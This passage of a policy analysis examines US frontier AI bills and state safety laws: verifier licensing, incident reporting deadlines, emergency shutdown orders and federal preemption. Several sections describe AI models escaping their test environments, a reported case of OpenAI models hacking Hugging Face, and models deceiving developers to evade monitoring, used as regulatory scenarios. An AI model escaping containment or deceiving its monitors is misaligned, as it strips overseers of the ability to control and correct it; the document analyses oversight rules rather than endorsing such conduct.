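The definition sets no upper limit on risk, and it lets a more profitable or useful model be more dangerous. A sensible verifier would presumably still find a way to fail the model with a 19% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, a risk few people would call acceptable. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count. The gains might go mainly to the developer and its customers, while the people who would die had no say.

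The test is reasonable in some respects, since federal agencies weigh costs against benefits in many areas, and a fixed ceiling might block a model whose medical uses would save far more lives than it endangered. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities. A verifier who put the chance of disaster at 1% and one who put it at 25% would reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and there is no agreed way to test for loss of control.

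The bill gives verifiers mixed incentives. A verifier must lose its license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some such protection, few firms might take on the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them.

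The start date for verification is also uncertain. A very large developer would have to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If no organization qualified, the duty would never begin. Congress would learn of this from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which would have to report every year on the supply and independence of verifiers.

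### Four kinds of incident

Unlike the framework and the audits, incident reporting would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its size. The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

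Only the category for materialized risks requires any harm. This is the main difference from the SANDBOX Act's 72-hour rule.

The FRONTIER Act also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. In the draft, both kinds of report went to CAISI. Police are better placed than a technical office to protect people in immediate danger, but they may not understand what a developer tells them about its model.

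A company that hid a theft of model weights for 60 days after the deadline could be fined up to $60 million, at a maximum of $1 million a day. That daily maximum is about 11% of the roughly $9 million a day that a company at the bottom of the top tier spends on AI. Executives would notice a fine of this size, but it probably wouldn't by itself change the plans of a company that expected to gain billions from silence. The penalty for operating without registration is much smaller, at $10,000 a day.

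The U.S. Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the incident reports, could sue for these penalties and ask a court to order compliance. Those states could therefore pursue a case even if the federal administration had little interest in enforcement.

### A model that gets out and harms no one

In a hypothetical case similar to the escape that Rep. Erin Houchin mentioned in July, a model under internal testing finds a flaw in its isolated environment late one Friday and reaches the open internet. Automated monitoring records unusual traffic at 6 a.m. on Saturday. Engineers investigate on Monday, confirm the escape at noon and shut the model down. The model has caused no damage or injuries.

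The harm category clearly doesn't apply. The category for weights applies only if the model copied its own weights out or someone else gained access to them. The deception category could apply if the model disguised its traffic, but the developer could argue that the test was designed to elicit this behavior, or that the episode showed no greater risk of catastrophe.

That leaves loss of control, which has no exception for tests and no minimum level of danger. A model operating on the internet without its developer's knowledge seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the term. But the bill doesn't define it, and the developer might argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the model off at any time. A one-sentence definition would settle the matter. Without one, developers would probably reach different conclusions about similar events.

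If the incident does count, the developer and an official could still disagree about when the report is due. The developer could say it learned the relevant facts at noon on Monday, which makes the report due at noon on Thursday. An official might say the alert on Saturday was enough, which makes it due at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply, because nobody was in imminent danger.

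The lab with $40 million in revenue would have the same duty as the largest company in the industry. Its report would be confidential. The public would learn of the episode, if at all, from the Under Secretary's annual report to Congress, which would contain only anonymous totals and would not be due until January 1, 2028.

Under a purely voluntary regime, the developer would decide whether to tell anyone about an escape. It might well do so, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after their tools breached other companies' systems, and a company with a CAISI agreement could share the information privately. But the developer would choose when to disclose and what to leave out, and it could keep an embarrassing escape secret without breaking any rule. Executive Order 14409 wouldn't change this.

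In this case, the bill would require developers to file a report that is now voluntary. The report is very short, so it would add little work for them, but it is unclear whether the government could do much with it.

### Gaps in the July bill

An incident report would need to include only the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer in the invented case could comply in three sentences, without explaining how the model got out, what it did during two and a half days online, or what had changed since. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but wouldn't have to.

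The bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to demand documents, question employees or inspect a laboratory after an incident. After an incident at a very large developer in the top tier, however, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment by a licensed verifier with access to internal records, and could then read the unredacted results and supporting material. That comes fairly close to an investigation. For developers in the two lower tiers, including any that had spent billions of dollars but earned little, the Under Secretary would have to rely mostly on what they chose to disclose.

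Employees are another possible source of information, but the July bill omits the June draft's protections for employees and contractors who lawfully report violations of federal AI law. Under the draft, an employee who suffered retaliation would have been able to get the job back, along with double back pay, damages and legal fees.

Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement on the draft but complained that it gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. That slightly overstates the gap, because any "member of the public," including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident under the bill. But the channel is for incidents, so it might not cover a complaint that a company was ignoring its own framework. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review the public's. The bill also wouldn't protect an employee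 whose identity was revealed.

The FRONTIER Act does little to establish the office that would receive all these reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that one line in the definitions section establishes the Under Secretary's position. The June draft had given most of the same work to CAISI, along with dedicated funding and authority to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The essay finds none of this in the July bill, which doesn't mention CAISI.

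Within 180 days, the office would have to set up two confidential reporting systems and write rules for safety frameworks, for licensing verifiers, and for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to count. It could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registration.

The missing funding authorization is the most serious of the gaps because so many of the other duties depend on the office. Without enough staff, the minimum requirements for frameworks would be late or weak, verifiers would wait for licenses, and incident reports would pile up unread. Congress could still fund the office through a separate spending bill, as it does for many programs.

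Trahan said that outside criticism improved the bill between June and July, and that Congress needs to act "before the next major incident". Her release, carried by Capitol Releases, welcomed the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the draft.

### The November revisions

Trahan's November 19 summary of an updated bill includes two changes to incident reporting. Developers would have to report near misses, and their duty to report would also cover incidents they should have known about.

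Under the July text, a developer would not have to report an attempted theft of model weights that failed at the last safeguard, because no unauthorized access had taken place. It also would not have to report a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Such failed attempts are likely to be far more common than successful thefts or escapes. If five developers each stopped a similar attack in the same month, only an office that received reports from all five could see the pattern.

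A duty to report near misses needs careful limits, so much will depend on the definition in the full text. Large companies constantly face attempted intrusions, and a model in training may test the boundaries of its environment many times a day. If developers had to report every attempt, the Under Secretary's office would get more reports than it could handle, but if they could decide for themselves which were serious, they might report very few.

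July's 72-hour reporting clock gave developers a reason not to look for trouble, since they might then never learn enough to start it. The revision addresses this by counting what a developer should have known. In the hypothetical escape, a company with no monitoring might have noticed nothing and would have broken no reporting rule in July's version. Under the revised standard, it could be liable if a reasonably careful developer would have caught the escape. That gives companies a reason to monitor their models closely, including the small labs that don't have to publish a framework.

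It would also make enforcement harder to predict. A court would have to decide what monitoring a careful developer does, in a field where practice changes every few months. A company might be fined for missing something that was obvious only in hindsight. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could help by describing the monitoring expected of large developers.

Neither change alone would protect the employee who sends a report, pay someone to read it or let an official investigate it. Near-miss reporting would add to the office's work, so its budget is a more pressing issue than it was in July.

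## Who could act if a report showed danger?

Even if a report shows that a model is dangerous, someone still has to restrict it or switch it off. Unless the law gives an official that power, the developer decides. Most developers would probably act if they agreed that the danger was real. But a developer might refuse if it thought officials were overreacting, or if stopping would ruin a launch it had promised to investors.

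In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone out of control and hacked into Hugging Face, a major repository of computer code (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Congress and the public learned of the danger, but no federal statute gave an official a power designed to overrule OpenAI's next decisions about the models.

The FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules could give a judge a limited way to get a model withdrawn. If a large developer's safety framework promised to withdraw any model that crossed a certain risk threshold, the judge could enforce that promise, but a vaguer promise would leave little to enforce.

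### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, Section 8 of the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The power would cover every frontier developer, including small labs that would not need a safety framework. An order could be narrow, for example applying to one group of users or lasting only as long as a named safeguard was missing.

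*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the emergency power applies only to dangers above the bill's 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold, while developers would have to report escapes that fall far short of it. Officials could therefore learn of an escape like OpenAI's and have no power to act on it unless they could explain how it might lead to a disaster on that scale. They could act before the disaster happened, since the bill requires only a "foreseeable and material risk" of one. That risk might not be hard to show for a model that has just broken into another company's systems.

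An order would go through five stages:

1. Warning. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Incident reports could also raise the alarm, but they go to the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to pass them on.
2. Provisional order. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves an order, which takes effect immediately. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
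3. Hearing. The developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. Final order. The Secretary makes a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding on current facts each time, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.
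5. Court review. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1 and the developer requests a hearing on March 11. The Secretary must decide by April 10, and the provisional order lapses on April 15, which leaves five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on April 15 would run until July 14, so the model could be out of use for 135 days before any renewal.

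If the Secretary hadn't decided by April 15, the provisional order would lapse and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. This protects the developer if the Secretary stalls, but a dangerous model could also go back on sale because of a staff shortage. The July bill provides no dedicated money for the office that would advise the Secretary.

The hearing is a fairly weak check. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would judge the Secretary's own order. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard.

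The court would also defer to the Secretary, overturning a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who weighed the danger differently would usually have to leave the order in place. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one followed, so they might never review the facts behind a provisional order that lapsed without a final one. Commerce's export controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day limit.

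Before making the formal finding, the Secretary must apply any relevant testing methods that the department has published. If the department had published none, it would not have to do a technical assessment, which gives it a small reason not to publish. The requirement might rarely apply to loss of control, which has no agreed test.

An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't fine-tune a banned model and release it under a new name. It would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them get around it. It would do little about strangers who had already downloaded the weights. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for hiding an incident, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

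The public and Congress would see more than they did in June, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send Congress a copy of every order, including provisional ones, within three days. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the risk had passed or the developer had met the stated conditions, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift one.

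### The only federal route

The bill would make this procedure "the exclusive means" for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill explicitly applies this limit to the President as well. If an agency used another law for that purpose, its action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

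The clause looks like a response to episodes such as the Anthropic letter, but it might not have stopped that letter. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he was concerned that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A court might decide that this was, in substantial part, a fear of imminent catastrophe, which would have made the letter invalid. It might just as well treat the letter as an ordinary export matter. Officials who wanted to avoid Section 8 would have a reason to describe their concerns as less than catastrophic.

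Oddly, an official worried about mass casualties would have to follow the full procedure, while one worried about a moderately dangerous model could use any other available law, with few of these protections for the developer. The clause would still help developers by making it much harder for the government to use a private letter to shut down a model over catastrophic risk.

### Who makes the first decision

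Section 8 lets a model's developer decide whether to release it, and the government can step in only if it finds that a catastrophe is imminent. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected to this in July. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he credits the bill with providing a way to halt deployment but says that companies would do their own cost-benefit analysis of high-risk models despite having a "strong incentive to release risky AI systems".

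Carson is right about how the bill works. No official has to approve a release, and even a verifier's finding that the safeguards are inadequate wouldn't block a release by itself.

The bill's sponsors talk more about which companies it regulates than about who decides whether a model is safe enough. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, who says that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. That is a good reason to spare small firms, but it doesn't explain why the largest firms should make that decision about their own dangerous models.

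The bill's supporters could give a better answer, which is that if every frontier model needed approval, a backlog at one office would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and the office would have no agreed test for some of the dangers. An emergency power delays a model only when officials have identified a danger. But it works best when a company can still withdraw the model. Decisions made after an open model's release often make little difference, so the case for outside approval is strongest for open models.

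### Other proposals to stop a model

Several other proposals from the second half of 2026 would let the government stop a model. They differ mainly in who would decide and whether the government would have to prove its case first. A dash marks a term that is open or unconfirmed.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing after the provisional order | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable |
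| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | A model that could cause catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | — | — |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | A model judged unsafe | The federal government | The company could challenge the decision in federal court | — |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | The government must make its case to the court | — |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | "Serious and immediate danger" | — | — | — |

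Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

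The bill's most useful addition is a technical requirement that developers build and maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary order a shutdown, but it does not separately require developers to be able to carry one out. Such a requirement matters most for a model that has already got onto other people's computers. A shutdown system on the developer's servers might not reach the model there, but a company that had built and practiced using one would probably respond faster.

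Homeland Security is a less obvious choice to run this than Commerce, where CAISI's model testers work. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, knows how to respond to attacks on infrastructure but is short of staff. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could block the other bill's shutdown power, so someone would have to reconcile them.

Senate negotiators considered letting the government block the release of certain unsafe models and giving developers a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were still discussing how much power to give the government. These details come from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks, which Stan (2026) summarized in *Senate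 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A duty of care applies from the start of a project and doesn't depend on an official noticing a problem. But it is vague about what a developer must do, and companies may learn what counts as reasonable only after a court case. A blocking power is more definite but applies later. As described, it concerns release, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a company was still testing or using internally. Section 8 would cover such a model.

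Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar led the talks. The framework Cruz had published a year earlier did not mention weapons or loss of control, but by September he was writing on X about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

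Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, would require the government to show a judge an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and defends the decision afterward. Anthropic's preference is understandable, because it had seen in June what an official could do without going to court. Requiring the government to go to court first also best protects the company's revenue.

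A court-first rule needn't be slow, since judges sometimes issue temporary restraining orders within a day. Evidence is the greater difficulty, because the government would have to persuade a judge that a model was dangerous when scientists may disagree about how to measure the danger and the developer would hold most of the data. Much would also depend on how likely a disaster had to be before a judge would act. A 5% chance of thousands of deaths is a serious risk by ordinary standards, but a judge might hesitate to call it imminent.

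The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still an outline. In her office's announcement, Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Her office also promises due process. Read on its own, "serious and immediate danger" could cover a model that endangered ten people, which Section 8 would not cover. The sponsors may still add a casualty threshold when they write the bill.

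Trahan's November summary of an updated FRONTIER Act adds another power, corrective orders, which could fill a gap in the July text. Suppose a verifier finds that a very large developer protects its model weights badly, but nobody is known to be trying to steal them. Under that text, the verifier can recommend better security, and the developer must describe in writing what it will do. The text doesn't plainly require the developer to fix the problem, and the Secretary could hardly call the danger imminent. A corrective order would let officials require the fix before an emergency and leave the model in use. The power's value will depend on what triggers an order and how a developer can appeal.

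### The risk of abuse and the risk of delay

The main argument against these powers is that an official could use them wrongly or for political reasons. The Anthropic episode makes this a practical concern, because nobody outside the government could rule out a political motive for the export letter.

Section 8 would improve on this with written reasons, access to the evidence and notice to Congress, but it would still give the decision to one political appointee. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but appoints that official and can ignore the advice, so the Under Secretary might not argue very hard.

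A mistaken order could be expensive. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $1.2 billion in 45 days, and Section 8 offers no compensation. The order would also hurt customers, including security teams that use the model to find flaws in their own software. The threat of an order might be enough to influence a company. An administration that disliked a developer's politics could mention a possible order in private and never have to defend one in court.

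The counterargument is that a real danger may unfold too quickly for a careful procedure. Somebody can copy stolen weights in hours, and a model running uncontrolled on the internet can break into more systems while lawyers prepare their filings. If the government needed full proof before acting, it could act confidently only when it was nearly too late.

Under the FRONTIER Act, though, most of the delay would come before the order. A developer could take the full 72 hours to report an escape to the Under Secretary, who would then have to read the report, judge it and alert the Secretary. The order could take effect the same day. Reports of immediate danger to life, due within 24 hours, would go to a law enforcement agency, which has no power to issue a Section 8 order and no duty under the bill to tell the Secretary. Sending these reports to the Secretary as well would be easy and would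 probably save more time than weakening the hearing.

The Secretary might also never use the power. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, and an official who shuts down a leading American model will face immediate complaints about lost revenue and the race with China. It would be hard to prove afterward that the order had prevented a disaster, so a Secretary worried about blame could easily wait too long.

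The two-stage design is a sensible response to both risks because it allows a quick order on limited evidence, then requires better evidence to keep the order in force. Its weakest point is the period before a final order, when no court can examine the facts. A court could review a provisional order within a week while leaving it in force, which would protect developers from a baseless order without delaying action against a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft protects developers more strongly but exposes the public to more of the risk when the evidence is uncertain.

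### Prospects in Congress

None of these powers is law. By early September, LegiScan showed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to committee in July. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, had pushed for a September markup, the committee session where members amend a bill and vote on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted to add language on containing models. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office on September 16, announced an appeal for faster action. In November the sponsors were still revising the bill.

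The Senate effort gained momentum and then stalled within a month. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Five days later, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the chance to act before the midterm elections "essentially shut". The American AI Security Act followed on September 18, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators' talks had stalled by September 29.

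The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. If they haven't passed, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to be reintroduced, with new numbers and new committee referrals. The Senate draft, Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act outline would be less affected because they haven't been introduced.

Democrats won the midterms and will take control of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The new majority will choose committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a markup. Cruz used this power when he canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

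The change probably helps the SAFE AI Act most, since two of its three sponsors are Democrats and it would leave states free to go further. The AI Kill Switch Act also has a Democratic lead sponsor. The FRONTIER Act's prospects are harder to judge. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft, though the sponsors have since revised much of it. Klobuchar's demand for government testing should carry more weight in the Senate talks than it did in September.

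President Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. A strict bill therefore needs substantial Republican support or the President's agreement. Emergency powers are awkward to negotiate because many Democrats may not want to give them to Trump's Commerce Secretary without strict limits, and Trump may not want to sign limits that name the President.

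Congress can hold hearings without the President's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs could summon Commerce officials and subpoena the June letter to Anthropic, the evidence behind it and the unpublished testing arrangement. This wouldn't let anyone stop a model, but lawmakers could learn how officials have used their existing powers.

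## What happens to safety duties already in state law?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report dangerous incidents. Most innovation-first plans would end or suspend those duties. The plans differ mainly in what federal duties developers would have instead.

### What the three states require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) all use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change within 30 days. A comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum shows where the laws differ.

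| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | No | $3 million for a repeat violation | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | Yes | $3 million for a repeat violation | Not yet in July 2026 |

Unless SB 315 sets another date, it will take effect on January 1, the same day as New York's law, because that is the default for Illinois laws passed in the spring.

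In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

Under SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report the theft within 72 hours. SB 53 does not require harm in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

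Some states also impose duties that others don't. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers and require developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York and Illinois require large developers to file ownership information with a state agency.

### One incident under four designs

A federal law could displace these state duties and put nothing in their place, replace them with a federal equivalent, freeze them for a fixed period, or set a federal floor and let states require more.

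Suppose a large California developer discovers on May 3, 2027 that a model its engineers use has been deceiving the company's monitoring software. The model has hurt nobody, but the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, the company must report the episode by May 18. The table shows what would happen to that report under each design, assuming the federal plan is law and fully operating.

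| Design | Proposals | Who gets the report | Due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in its place | 2025 moratorium; National Policy Framework | Nobody | No deadline |
| Temporary freeze | Great American AI Act draft (June) | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | May 18 |
| Federal equivalent | FRONTIER Act (July) | Under Secretary for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | May 6 |
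| Federal floor | Trahan's revision (November) | California's emergency office and the federal government | May 18 for California; the federal date depends on the final text |

The 2025 moratorium belongs in the first group because it created no federal safety duties for the years it would have covered, although its end date makes it look like a temporary freeze. Its supporters cut it from ten years to five in a late compromise, but the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

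The National Policy Framework is harder to place because it is a list of requests to Congress. Proskauer's *State AI Laws* says it tracks the December 2025 executive order, which targets state AI laws. The Framework would stop states from regulating AI development, and its one sentence on frontier models would only have security agencies make plans and consult developers. The company could tell those agencies about its deceptive model but wouldn't have to. Congress could follow the Framework and still add a reporting duty, though the White House didn't ask for one.

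The December order does not displace any state law. It relies on lawsuits and funding pressure, since states with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal broadband funds, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. California's SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state yields to the pressure.

The June draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper thought this could displace all three state frontier AI laws. The draft also set federal duties, but in the House text its transparency and reporting section would expire after three years too, unless Congress renewed it. Companies would then resume reporting to California, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

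The draft's list of incidents left out deception, so the company would have had to classify the episode as either a loss of control or a failure of the model's "risk-mitigation measures". The second label probably fits, since monitoring is such a measure, but a reluctant company could have disputed it.

Trahan's November summary changes the FRONTIER Act from a federal equivalent to a federal floor, which states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act outline would also let states go further. Under a floor, a company would report to both the federal and state governments unless one agreed to accept the other's report.

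### How far the FRONTIER Act's ban reaches

Under Section 9 of the July bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, no state could "adopt or enforce" a requirement on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The ban has no end date.

The word "new" makes it unclear whether the ban covers laws already in force. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so California could argue that the ban applies only to later laws. But the clause bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that Congress would intend to cover existing ones. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. However, a judge would start with the statute's text, and a sponsor's summary carries little weight in court. If the sponsors want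 to displace the three laws, they could name them in the bill.

For some companies, the federal duties would also be lighter than the state duties they replace. California requires a safety framework from, for example, a conglomerate that earned $900 million last year, has spent $800 million on AI over three years, and has trained one frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, because the company's AI spending is below $1 billion, and Section 9 would stop California from requiring one. Conversely, the bill would require a framework from a lab with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending, though California does not. Companies like this lab are probably more common at the frontier than companies like the conglomerate.

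The part of Section 9 on incident reports is the most loosely worded. Its heading refers to frontier AI, but the text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no requirement that the model be large or the danger catastrophic. A state might want the makers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients. It might not be able to require this, though it could still make hospitals report the errors, because the bill protects general laws, rules for those who use AI, child-safety laws and rules for a state's own purchases. ARI warned in July that drafting problems could extend the ban to laws about harm to patients and consumers, and this wording supports the warning.

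The ban is also surprisingly narrow. A state law that made developers secure their model weights, or withhold a model that could help build a weapon, would not require disclosure, auditing or reporting, so Section 9 doesn't plainly forbid it. Developers would answer that the exemption for rules on AI use applies only if a state puts no substantive obligations on model development, which suggests that Congress wanted states out of that field. If the states won the argument, they could ban dangerous releases but still couldn't require developers to hand over the test results that would show which releases were dangerous.

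### A gap between the old duties and the new

Suppose the July text became law on March 1, 2027. Section 9 has no delayed start, so California would lose its power to enforce the reporting duty that day. The federal duties would arrive in stages:

- March 1, 2027: Developers must publish transparency reports with new models, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk to life.
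- August 28, 2027: This is the deadline for the Under Secretary to open a channel for other incident reports and to finish the rules for frameworks and verifiers.
- March 1, 2028: The first safety frameworks and compliance audits fall due.
- One year after the first verifier with room for a client gets a license: The largest developers must hire a verifier.

The company might never have to report the deception it discovered on May 3. The bill requires the 72-hour report to go through the Under Secretary's channel, which might not exist for another 117 days, and California could no longer demand a report. The bill doesn't plainly require the company to report the episode once the channel opens.

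Carson, ARI's president, made the same objection about audits, saying the private market for checking developers "will take years to set up", while the preemption would take effect immediately. Illinois would lose its audits at once, and federal compliance audits would begin at least a year later.

State attorneys general might also have to wait. The bill lets them opt in to receive reports and sue over violations, but under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. An Under Secretary who delays the regulations or never writes them could arguably keep attorneys general from doing either.

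The deadlines may be optimistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs a presidential appointment and Senate confirmation, while this one would need only the Secretary's choice. That could speed up hiring, but the bill sets no date for it, and the office has no dedicated funding.

The gap is a bigger worry for incident reporting than for companies' safety frameworks and procedures. Frameworks already published would presumably stay online, and few companies would abandon their safety procedures for a year just because no state could fine them. But an incident report that arrives six months late can't help anyone respond.

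A simple fix is to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, as AVERI, the AI auditing institute, asked in comments that appear in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Congress could apply this to each subject separately, so that California's reporting duty would end when the federal reporting channel opened and Illinois's audits would end when federal ones began. Companies would have to deal with two sets of rules for a few months, but that is a small burden compared with the risk of a period with no rules.

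### The ban could outlive the duties

The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a more lasting version of this problem. The July bill doesn't tie the preemption clause to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the transparency sections, the ban on state rules could remain, with no end date.

The essay predicts a First Amendment challenge like those brought by NetChoice, a technology trade group that has persuaded courts to block several state internet laws. A developer could argue that a compulsory safety framework forces it to speak. When one part of a federal statute is unconstitutional, courts usually remove that part and keep the rest unless Congress clearly wanted otherwise. A standard severability clause would have the same effect, so the sponsors also need a sentence saying that Section 9 stops applying to a subject if a court strikes down the matching federal duty.

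If a federal law preempts state safety duties and a court then strikes down the federal ones, neither set remains in force. Preemption adds little to this risk for public frameworks, because the First Amendment also binds California, and SB 53's framework duty would almost certainly be struck down anyway. The risk is greater for incident reports, since a confidential report to a regulator is much easier to defend than compulsory publication, and a state reporting duty might well have survived without preemption. The loss would be worse still if the federal duties failed because of a flaw found only in the federal law, since preemption would have removed state duties that no court had found fault with.

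The duties could also fail without any lawsuit. If the Secretary never appointed an Under Secretary, or Congress never funded the office, developers would have nobody to report to and states still couldn't step in. Given how little the bill does to set up the office, this seems at least as likely as a defeat in court. Congress would have to tie the ban to whether the federal system was operating, because a clause tied to the legal validity of the federal duties wouldn't help.

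### Bullock's objection to the June draft

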